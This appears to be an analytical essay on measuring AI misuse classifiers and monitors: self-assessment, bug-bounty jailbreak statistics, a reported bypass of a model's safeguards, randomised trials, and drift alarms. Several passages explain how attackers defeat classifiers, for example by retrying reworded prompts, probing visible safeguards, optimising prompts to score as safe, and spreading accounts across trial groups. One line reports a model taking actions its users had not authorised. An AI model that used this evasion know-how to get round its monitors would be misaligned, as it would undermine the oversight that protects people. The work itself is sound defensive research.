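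*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives an example of a monitor making the same mistake as the model it monitors. A harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and a monitor that read the model's internal state just before the reply also flagged it. Llama-3-8B answered the same prompt, and the monitor raised no alarm at that point. The mistake here was a false alarm, but such a monitor could also miss a dangerous request that the model fails to recognise.

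### Anthropic's self-assessment study

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. The method takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

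A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), gives further details. It puts the extra computation at less than 2% on production traffic, whereas a separate safety model can need nearly a quarter of a system's computing power. Users don't see the assessment, and it isn't added to the conversation. Each night, the system groups the flags by customer and passes accounts with several serious flags in a day to the safeguards team.

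Claude was trained in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to learn from. Claude then practised in simulated conversations. It was rewarded for formatting its assessment correctly, for correctly identifying violations, their categories and refusals, and for giving a priority close to the stronger model's.

In the main result, Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, a model prompted to look for misuse, had flagged as potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones. In a comparison of four models of different sizes, recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, according to 凤凰网. The 96% and Fable 5's 78% presumably come from different tests and so aren't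 directly comparable.

The researchers also removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested the model on the category they had removed. Recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. This is encouraging, because a developer can't train a classifier on every kind of misuse. But Claude had surely read a great deal about fraud beforehand. The test shows that it can apply general knowledge to a category missing from its assessment training, but doesn't show that it would recognise a form of misuse that nobody has described.

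A false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 100,000 false flags in 10 million conversations, far more than a product could tolerate if each flag blocked an answer. But "potentially harmful" covers much more than weapons. If 1% of traffic were potentially harmful, about 44% of the flags would be correct, and the nightly grouping by customer would help staff focus on the worst accounts.

### Agreement with a stronger classifier

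The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which is not the same as recall. Let *r* be the stronger classifier's own recall, *a* the share of its correct flags that self-assessment also raises, and *b* the share of its misses that self-assessment catches. Then

true recall = *a* × *r* + *b* × (1 − *r*).

If the stronger classifier catches 60% of misuse and all its flags are correct, *a* is 78%. Self-assessment's true recall is then 78% if it does equally well on the misuse that the stronger classifier missed, but only 47% if it catches none of it. The agreement figure is the same in both cases.

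*b* is probably lower than *a*, because Claude learned to assess conversations from a stronger Claude model and, as 凤凰网 notes, will inherit that model's blind spots. Shared training may also explain part of the improvement with size. A larger model can imitate its teacher more closely, so it would agree more often with a judge similar to that teacher even if it found no more real misuse.

The comparison can also make self-assessment look worse than it is. If 10 of every 100 flags from the stronger classifier were wrong and self-assessment raised none of those 10, self-assessment would have caught 78 of 90 real cases, or 87%. And whenever self-assessment catches something the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts it as a false positive. Anthropic could correct for both effects by having people label a sample of the conversations on which the two disagree. To learn what both miss,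 it would also need labels for conversations that neither flagged.

The misuse that self-assessment uncovered is stronger evidence than the agreement rate. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. According to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led the company to a group using Claude Code to automate investment scams. It also detected attempts to copy Claude's reasoning to train other models, and cases in which Claude took actions that users hadn't authorised.

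These discoveries show that self-assessment caught some serious misuse that the other methods had missed. They don't give its recall, because nobody knows how much misuse it also missed. They also show why it matters whether recall is measured by account or by conversation. A classifier that caught the only harmful conversation from each of 90 accounts, but missed all 100,000 from another, would have a recall of 99% by account and 0.09% by conversation.

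Random sampling can also find misuse on that scale. If each violation was a separate conversation, 10,000 random reviews would have had about a 63% chance of including at least one, even among a billion conversations. A modest random review is therefore worth running continuously, even though it will almost never find a lone attacker who sends a single request.

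## Testing against attackers who adapt

Recall estimated from live traffic covers only the misuse that people had a reason to try at the time. A shadow deployment gives attackers no reason to adapt to the new classifier, so the log contains only the disguises they developed to evade earlier safeguards. When the classifier starts blocking, its recall can fall even if the classifier and its threshold stay the same.

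### How blocking changes recall

An attacker can simply keep trying. Suppose a classifier has the same chance of catching each reworded version of a dangerous request, whatever happened to the others. If its recall is *r*, the chance that it catches all of *k* versions is *r*^*k*:

| Versions the attacker tries | Chance of catching them all at 95% recall | Chance at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
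| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

A shadow log mostly reflects the top row, because attackers who aren't blocked don't need to retry. Recall per request in a live log can also be misleading. If an attacker is blocked 19 times and gets the answer on the 20th try, recall is 95% even though the attack succeeded. A developer should therefore also estimate how many attackers eventually got through.

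The table is only a rough guide. Retrying is less effective than it implies if the classifier catches similar versions of a request it has already blocked, which it probably will. An attacker who learns from each block will do better. If the developer closes an account after three flags, a classifier with 95% recall stops 86% of these attackers before they get an answer, unless they open new accounts.

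Recall can fall after launch even though fewer dangerous requests get through. Suppose 80 people each make a plain dangerous request and 20 each make a disguised one, and the classifier catches 95% of the plain requests and 60% of the disguised ones. Recall is 88%, and 12 requests get through. If blocking drives away 60 of the people who make plain requests, recall falls to 78%, but only nine requests get through. A developer who looked only at recall would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had become less useful.

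Some detectors are much more useful offline than for blocking attacks live. Self-assessment, in which Claude rates the safety of its own conversations, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. But when Zhang, Xia and colleagues used it to block attacks live, it cut their success rate only from 79% to 54%. The two results measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure adaptation alone. Anthropic uses self-assessment offline, where attackers don't see the verdict and so can't adjust their prompts until it changes. But an attacker already has the answer by the time anyone acts on the flag.

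### Visible and hidden safeguards

During live use, a developer could try to hide blocks from attackers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that made the model less helpful, without telling users, when they asked for help building frontier language models. After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised. On 11 June 2026, two days after launch, it revised the model's system card to say that flagged requests openly fall back to an Opus model.

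"Visible safeguards can be probed", Anthropic said in an explanation that appears on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison (2026), so they have to be robust, which takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives, but it now considered this the wrong trade-off.

Attackers can't probe a silent classifier in a shadow deployment either, so it can perform well with a narrow target and a high threshold. Once it starts blocking requests, the developer may have to add a safety margin, which will make it flag more harmless requests. A shadow deployment can therefore overestimate recall and underestimate the false alarms that users will eventually experience.

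Hiding the block permanently would be a poor solution. Users who received worse answers because of a false alarm couldn't tell what had happened or complain, so the developer would lose a useful source of information about faults. A determined attacker might still discover the safeguard by comparing the answers with another model's.

### Red-team results as rates

Developers pay red teamers to invent attacks that don't appear in past traffic. Replaying old attacks costs less but is a much weaker test. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier red teaming, and about 1.4% of the attacks got past the best version. The people who wrote those attacks had been trying to beat other classifiers and had no chance to adjust to the probe. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of Fable 5 and Opus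 4.8, likewise found that fixed attacks hardly worked any more and that most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapt.

Cunningham and colleagues put four versions of their system through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a strategy as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts and assume that discoveries are independent.

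| System | High-risk weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per million queries (95% interval) | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Last-generation", with separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0 |

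The estimated rate for the production system is just over a quarter of the rate for the oldest one, but none of the differences between individual systems is statistically significant. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The exercise was too small to show a statistically significant improvement over the oldest system, because even if participants had found no weaknesses, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual 5% level.

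Participants found eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems combined, less than half the oldest system's rate. This is the best statistical evidence of progress in the table, but it also isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). The true uncertainty is greater because one skilled participant may find several related weaknesses, which aren't independent.

In the exercises for the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made participants more effective, so the newer systems may be better than the rates suggest. The systems also guarded different models.

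The number of queries is a rough measure of effort, since a participant can write one carefully or have a program send thousands. The researchers counted queries only from accounts with more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the access for other work. This rule could also exclude an attacker whose prompts the classifier rarely caught.

Time may be a better unit. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and its one high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries would usually take less time than a single discovery, even if both systems were equally hard to break. Other measures of time don't show steady progress either. The universal attack on the single exchange classifier took 100 hours, whereas the high-risk weaknesses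 in the later two-stage system took an average of 33.

### Who does the attacking

The zero for the two-stage system in the last column of the table covers only bounty participants. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who relied on the bounty alone would have believed that nobody could fully break it. The production system also has a zero, and the paper doesn't mention any comparable expert attack on it, successful or not.

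In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about universal jailbreaks, Xander Davies reports that testers broke every system they examined, but that the time they needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Time to a successful attack is a more useful measure than whether anyone succeeds, because the developer can compare it with how long its staff take to notice an attacker and close the account.

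Even this measure depends on the attackers' tools. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that in 2026 the company compared an automated red-teaming system with human participants in bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

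These results are for individual questions, so they don't show how often the system found a universal jailbreak. But if attackers get similar tools, the earlier figure of 1,736 human hours without a universal jailbreak will no longer indicate how long a classifier can withstand attack. Anthropic says it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

### A closed exercise and a public challenge

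In early 2025, Anthropic published the results of two tests of its first Constitutional Classifiers. The first test was a closed exercise on the prototype, and the second was a week-long public challenge using a later version that covered only chemical weapons.

| | Closed exercise | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
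| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic reports that nobody passed all eight levels of the public challenge in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and the company judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have announced that nobody had passed every level. The prizes may have influenced the timing, since the company did not offer any until the third day.

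The numbers don't show that the public was better at finding universal jailbreaks than the closed group. At a rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, a group working for 3,000 hours would find none about 44% of the time. The closed group also faced a much stricter prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and so should have been harder to break. The 3,700 hours exclude everyone who failed to pass the first question. Including them, the public challenge drew 13,960 users and more than 10,000 hours of effort.

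Participants in the challenge had an easier task than real attackers in some ways. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone building a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in live use it could have updated them. But a real attacker may have more time, expertise and money than someone competing for a $20,000 prize.

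### The bypass of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 after extensive red teaming of its new safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch post, participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one during brief testing. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. This last test used only techniques that Anthropic could have prepared for.

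If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours, by the rule of three. If the true rate were one every 10,000 hours, a 1,000-hour test would find none about 90% of the time. A public effort the size of the 2025 challenge, which drew 10,000 hours in a week, would find one a week on average.

Researchers at Amazon found a narrower attack that got past the safeguards and led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic also rejected a hacker's separate claim to have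 jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (Tom's Hardware) describes the fix as a single filter for a single technique. The 99% figure therefore measures recall on an attack that Anthropic already had when it trained the classifier, not performance against a variation that someone devised after being blocked.

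### How serious was it?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, relatively simple and previously known. The company objected that recalling models over such findings would halt almost all new releases across the industry. It also told Fortune (2026) that the same jailbreak could probably get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, told The Atlantic that Fable 5's behaviour was "the model working as intended" for defensive work, a remark Willison quotes.

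The government's case is harder to assess because its letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. The government may have had information it did not share.

After two more weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic therefore classed the bypass as minor, meaning that the bypass reached only the safety margin and unlocked no dangerous capability. Anthropic also said that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

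These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because less capable models' ability to find these vulnerabilities doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found with the same technique in other software. To settle that, testers would have to apply the technique to programs with known vulnerabilities that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its most powerful models, but it was judging its own product and did not describe such a test.

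In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that makes the disagreement easier to define. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds no capability gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass added none, so someone who thought it was serious would have to dispute that claim first.

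The scale would have been more useful before the launch. The bounty had been offered for a universal jailbreak, but the government acted on a narrow one, so a clean result did not address the government's concern. Developers and regulators should agree in advance on how serious a bypass must be to justify restricting a model, and then test for bypasses of that severity.

### What each result can support

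If a developer states the test conditions, it can still make useful claims about a classifier that attackers will study and try to beat.

| Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | The classifier flagged this share of the misuse we found in these weeks, while it was blocking nobody. |
| Recorded attacks | The new version still stops attacks that worked on earlier ones. |
| Bug bounty | These participants, with these rewards and this feedback, found this many weaknesses in this many hours. |
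| Expert or automated red teaming | An attacker with this skill and these tools can, or so far cannot, break the classifier in this time. |
| A bypass reported after launch | This technique worked on this version and gave this much help beyond existing tools. |

None of these results measures recall against the people who will attack the live product, and combining them doesn't help. For instance, multiplying a bounty's success rate by the number of suspicious accounts in a shadow log would produce a meaningless figure, because the rate and the count describe different groups of people.

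Red-team results also stop applying when the developer changes the classifier. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the public used those safeguards for only three days.

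## Switching the classifier on: staged release and randomised trials

Only live use shows how ordinary users react to being blocked, because red teamers are not ordinary users and a silent run blocks nobody. Some users retry or reword the request until it gets through, some give up, and some leave the product. Once blocking starts, reviewers receive appeals and complaints as well as flags. Live use can also show whether fewer people obtain dangerous help, which is the classifier's purpose.

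These outcomes are easy to measure badly. People retry after being blocked, so the developer should follow each blocked account for several days and record whether the user eventually got the answer. The analysis must also include users who leave, as frustrated biologists may.

Misuse can seem to fall because a block ends the conversation and leaves reviewers with less evidence. The main outcome should therefore be the number of accounts that obtained harmful help, and reviewers should look for those accounts in the same way whether or not the classifier was blocking. Blocked users may also take the same request elsewhere. The developer can check whether they try one of its weaker models, but it can't see whether they go to a competitor, so a fall in misuse on one product probably overstates the fall overall.

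### Designs for a live test

The best design depends on what the developer still needs to learn:

| Design | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small staged release with automatic rollback | Checking that blocking works before most users encounter it | Far too small to measure misuse |
| Random assignment of users | Measuring false alarms, retries and departures in a consumer product | One person may hold accounts in both groups |
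| Random assignment of organisations | Business customers whose staff share projects and administrators | Needs more users for the same precision |
| Stepped introduction, in which every group gets the classifier at a randomly chosen time | Launching everywhere, but not all at once | Changes in attacks over time can look like effects of the classifier |
| New classifier against old, with a non-inferiority margin | Replacing a classifier that already works | Doesn't show how much misuse either one prevents |

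If the developer sends 1% of 10 million conversations to a new classifier that flagged 0.05% of traffic in its shadow run, it should expect about 50 flags. Assuming flags are independent, 100 would almost certainly mean a fault, but 60 or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The rollback rule, like the pass mark for the shadow run, needs both a lower and an upper limit. Rolling back should restore the old classifier so that users still have one.

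Medical researchers use the randomised designs in routine care, as O'Brien and Weinfurt show in *The Embedded Pragmatic Clinical Trial Ecosystem*. One suicide-prevention trial assigned 18,882 people individually. An infection-control trial assigned 53 whole hospitals, with 339,902 patients. A third trial tested whether adding information about normal results to spine-scan reports would reduce unnecessary treatment, and introduced the change in steps at 98 clinics.

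A developer could copy the stepped design by dividing its customers into 20 groups and switching on the classifier for four groups each week, in random order. Until the last week, it can compare groups that have the classifier with groups still waiting for it. This helps if a jailbreak published in the third week increases misuse, because comparing each group's misuse only before and after its start date would make the classifier appear to have caused the increase.

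A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new classifier is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. MASAI used this design for interval cancers. If 20 accounts per million obtain harmful help under the old classifier, the developer might tolerate up to 25 under the new one. A small trial will usually find "no significant difference", so that result is not enough to show non-inferiority. Anthropic published no non-inferiority margin when it replaced Fable 5's biology classifier in August.

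### Attackers with accounts in both groups

Random assignment gives a fair comparison only if the treatment of one account doesn't affect what happens on another. An attacker with five accounts has a 97% chance of having at least one in the group without the new classifier, and can use that one.

Suppose 100 attackers each have one account in each group and misuse both. When the classifier starts blocking in one group, they move all their work to their accounts in the other. The number of accounts obtaining harmful help falls from 100 to zero in the first group and stays at 100 in the second. The trial makes the classifier look perfectly effective, although all 100 attackers still get the help they want.

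The developer can reduce this problem by assigning accounts to the same group if they share a payment method, phone number or device. But the most capable attackers will hide such links most carefully. Assigning whole countries would keep more of an attacker's accounts together, but would leave very few units to compare. The developer should also check whether misuse rose in the comparison group after the trial began, which would suggest that attackers were moving into it.

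### How many users a trial needs

Suppose 20 accounts per million obtain harmful help, and the developer hopes a new classifier will cut this to 10. For rare outcomes, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the new classifier. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Here *n* is 7.85 × 0.00003 / 0.00001², or about 2.4 million. The whole comparison would rest on about 47 accounts in one group and 24 in the other.

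The same calculation, with a small adjustment for common outcomes, gives very different answers for other questions:

| Question | Rates compared | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| Do fewer users get a false alarm in a month? | 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| Does confirmed misuse halve? | 20 and 10 per million | 2.4 million |
| Does confirmed misuse fall by a fifth? | 20 and 16 per million | 18 million |
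| Does the new classifier let through at most 25% more than the old? | 20 per million in both | 13 million |
| Does very rare misuse halve? | 1 and 0.5 per 100 million | 4.7 billion |

These are minimum figures. If reviewers find only half of the misuse in each group, the trial needs twice as many users. Assigning organisations instead of individuals multiplies the requirement by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of users in each organisation and ρ is the correlation between colleagues' outcomes. With 50 users per organisation and a correlation of 0.02, the trial needs roughly twice as many users as it would if individuals were assigned.

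A few thousand users are therefore enough to compare false alarms, and the developer of a popular product could run a trial on fairly rare misuse. Catastrophic misuse is too rare to study this way. The trial in the last row would need more people than are alive, and a trial for an attack that happens once in a decade would need even more. If nobody in the protected group built a weapon during the trial, that would not be evidence that the classifier works, because almost certainly nobody in the other group would have built one either. For such misuse, the developer has to rely on red teaming and planted cases.

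### Field experiments on content moderation

No AI laboratory appears to have published a randomised trial of a misuse classifier. Comparing existing groups of users is a poor substitute. Anthropic lets some users use models whose output its classifiers don't restrict, but it did not choose those users at random. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* says that the company may temporarily apply stricter filters to people who repeatedly break its rules. Users with stricter filters would therefore show more misuse than others even if the filters worked well.

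The closest published experiments come from social media. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor could hide a comment only after a member had reported it, by which time many people had read it. Views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, a classifier scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and the published averages imply a fall of about 70% for comments.

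Neither filter had a detectable effect on how often people visited or how much they posted, including how much offensive content they wrote. This is good evidence that filtering didn't drive many ordinary users away, but weaker evidence about people who write offensive content. Nextdoor assigned readers to the two groups, so it hid an author's offensive post from some readers whichever group the author was in. The trial therefore couldn't compare authors whose posts were hidden with authors whose posts weren't.

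Offensive writing was also rare. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is about half the average for offensive comments written in the second trial. Even 100,000 users were therefore too few to rule out a substantial fall in those comments.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a trial with 97,616 Reddit users in 33 communities. Half of them saw a warning if a draft post broke a community's rules. They submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts stayed up. Reddit's automatic moderator removed 34.9% fewer of their contributions, so volunteers had less to review. Removals by volunteers did not fall.

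The researchers suspected that some users had reworded bad posts just enough to get past the automatic rules. As evidence, they reported that among people who submitted a post, volunteers removed 17.7% more posts from those who had seen the guidance. But the guidance had led some people not to post at all, so those who still posted were not comparable with posters who hadn't seen it. They also contributed on 29.5% more days, whereas the full trial found no increase. Rewording may well have happened, but the researchers couldn't separate its effect from the change in who posted in this analysis.

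The trial also shows a milder form of interference between groups. Posts written with guidance received 28.6% more comments, but they competed for attention with posts written without it, and the researchers warn that the benefit might shrink once everyone had the tool. In a classifier trial, the groups would compete for reviewers' time. If the new classifier filled the review queue with false alarms, reviewers would take longer to reach real misuse in both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the delay.

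### Using a threshold instead of random assignment

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022 without using random assignment. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold, and above a higher one it deleted them and warned the author. A comment just above the higher threshold is much like one just below it, so any sudden difference in what happens next is probably due to the deletion.

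Other systems and user reports also affected which comments Facebook deleted, so crossing the threshold only made deletion more likely. The researchers corrected for this with

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome / jump in the share deleted.

If the share deleted rises from 20% to 60% at the threshold and later violations fall by 0.04 per user, the effect of a deletion is 0.1 fewer later violations (0.04 / 0.4).

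For users without a recent violation, deletion reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted in the next week by 0.12, about half the average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. Deletion also made these users post less at first, but that effect faded within weeks, while the reduction in violations lasted. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect, which agrees with the Nextdoor results. Grüning and Katsaros think the difference is that Facebook told people when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them.

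A visible block by a safety classifier is more like deleting a comment than hiding one. But most people who threaten someone in a Facebook thread have probably just lost their temper, and a warning may do little to deter someone planning an attack. The measured outcome also depended on what Facebook's systems and users caught, so someone who learned to word threats more carefully could have appeared to stop making them.

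A developer could use the same method on its own logs without removing protection from anyone. But it would learn only about borderline requests, and the method fails if attackers adjust their prompts to score just below the threshold.

### Who may go without protection

Doctors usually consider a randomised trial ethical only if there is clinical equipoise, meaning that experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. A trial that left a random group of users without any weapons filter would not meet that standard, because red teaming has already shown that such filters stop many dangerous answers. Patients in a placebo trial can consent to the risk they take, but here the risk would fall on potential victims of a biological weapon, and nobody can consent on their behalf. The trial also could never be large enough to measure catastrophic misuse, so it would create this risk without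 showing whether the filter reduces it.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise similar objections to randomising moderation on Facebook. Leaving some users unmoderated exposes others to harmful content, and malicious users could exploit the random assignment. If half of a chatbot's new accounts had no filter, an attacker would need to open only two accounts, on average, to get an unfiltered one.

Withholding a classifier at random differs from the ways developers already leave people unprotected. They sold models without these classifiers for years, but those earlier models could give an attacker less help. They still exempt some customers, but a developer can grant an exemption based on who the customer is, while random assignment would give the same access to anyone.

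Several other comparisons are acceptable because every user keeps a safeguard that experts consider adequate. The developer can compare an old classifier with a new one that has done equally well in red teaming, or add an extra classifier for a random half of users. It can test whether blocked users behave differently when they get a refusal rather than a weaker model's answer. It can also vary the width of the safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless. For spam and other harms that the company can detect and largely undo, a brief period without a filter may be justified. In every case, someone outside the project should be able to stop the trial.

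Researchers may not need each user's consent for such comparisons. *AppealMod* (2023) describes an experiment on Reddit in which a bot guided some banned users through their appeals. The researchers didn't tell users about the experiment because moderators thought people would behave differently if they knew. A university ethics board waived consent because it judged the risk minimal. A comparison of two adequate classifiers could also qualify as minimal risk, but the board would have to consider the risk to outsiders as well as to users.

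An AI developer should also get an outside review before it enrols anyone in a trial. Yale's ethics board approved the two Nextdoor studies in May 2023 and October 2024, months after users had entered each trial. Nextdoor had built the filters and supplied the data, so the approvals presumably covered the academics' analysis.

### When an estimate expires

Developers often keep changing a classifier after launch. On the day Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that the company was already working to improve its safeguards. Three weeks later, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier, which made earlier estimates of false alarms in cybersecurity out of date. Anthropic has since warned that the classifiers may change again as it learns from live use. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* therefore describes any score measured with the classifiers switched on as a "moving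 target".

Some changes invalidate more of the evidence than others:

| Change | Estimates in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new country, product or group of customers | Flag rate, false-positive rate and precision | Label a sample of the new users' conversations |
| A new version of the main model | All of them, if the classifier reads the model's replies or activations | The full shadow run |
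| A retrained classifier | All of them | The full shadow run and red teaming |
| A rewritten policy | All of them, because the correct labels have changed | Relabel stored samples, then run any retrained classifier in shadow |
| A different threshold | All except prevalence | Recalculate from logged scores and label conversations near the new threshold |
| A new jailbreak | Recall | Red teaming and planted cases that use the technique |

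Between these changes, the developer should send the same few hundred harmful and harmless test items through the live system every day. Their scores should barely move, so a sudden shift means something has changed in the system rather than in how people use it. The developer must keep these items out of the training data and should maintain a separate, regularly updated set for new attacks.

Daily test items can also catch faults that produce no error message. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran three reasoning models as monitors with a limit of 16 tokens. All three used up the limit before answering, so none returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts. Software that replaces a missing score with a default would have treated every conversation as checked.

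### Alarms for changes in traffic

Fixed test items can't show whether users' behaviour has changed, so a developer can also monitor the distribution of classifier scores on live traffic. Leong tested an alarm that compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set and goes off when the two distributions differ too much. Each of 800 test runs began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of a new kind, most of them harmful.

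The alarm first went off after the switch in 91.5% of runs, or 86.8% when Leong also required it to stay silent on a matching run with no switch. With the shorter window, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to go off. No run ended without an alarm, so all the failures were false alarms.

These results come from a much easier task than monitoring a real product, because the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. Leong also points out that the test measured a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. In a simulation with smaller changes, about 20% of traffic had to shift before the alarm detected the change 80% of the time. When Leong mixed in creative writing, code and other ordinary harmless material, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm on representative traffic brought it down to 2.6%.

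Most worryingly, the alarm on one classifier's scores rarely detected successful attacks. Leong tested it with 22 prompts that attackers' software had optimised to fool that classifier. The alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because a harmful prompt that gets a safe score looks like ordinary traffic.

Sandoval and Topcu tried to avoid this weakness with an alarm based on their probes' estimates of how likely each decision was to be wrong. They tested it by adding ten categories of harm to recorded traffic, one at a time, and raising each one's share steadily from zero to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, by which point about 420 of the added items would have arrived. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic. A simpler alarm based on the classifier's scores also went off in all 100 runs with added harm, slightly later but with no false alarms,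 so the probes were not clearly better.

The probes' advantage is that the developer can retrain them without changing the classifier. After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled fresh cases and updated the probes. In 79 of 100 episodes, this kept both recall and the false-positive rate within 5 percentage points of their earlier levels, usually with about 600 labels. But the update improved recall in only 44 of those 79, and the median change was 1.4 points, so many of the systems may not have needed much repair.

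Updating the alarm can also cause it to miss later attacks. In a further test, Sandoval and Topcu added each new kind of attack to the traffic that the alarm treated as normal before introducing the next. In two of five sequences, a later attack did not trigger the alarm. A developer should therefore keep the original reference traffic and continue comparing new traffic against it, even after accepting an update.

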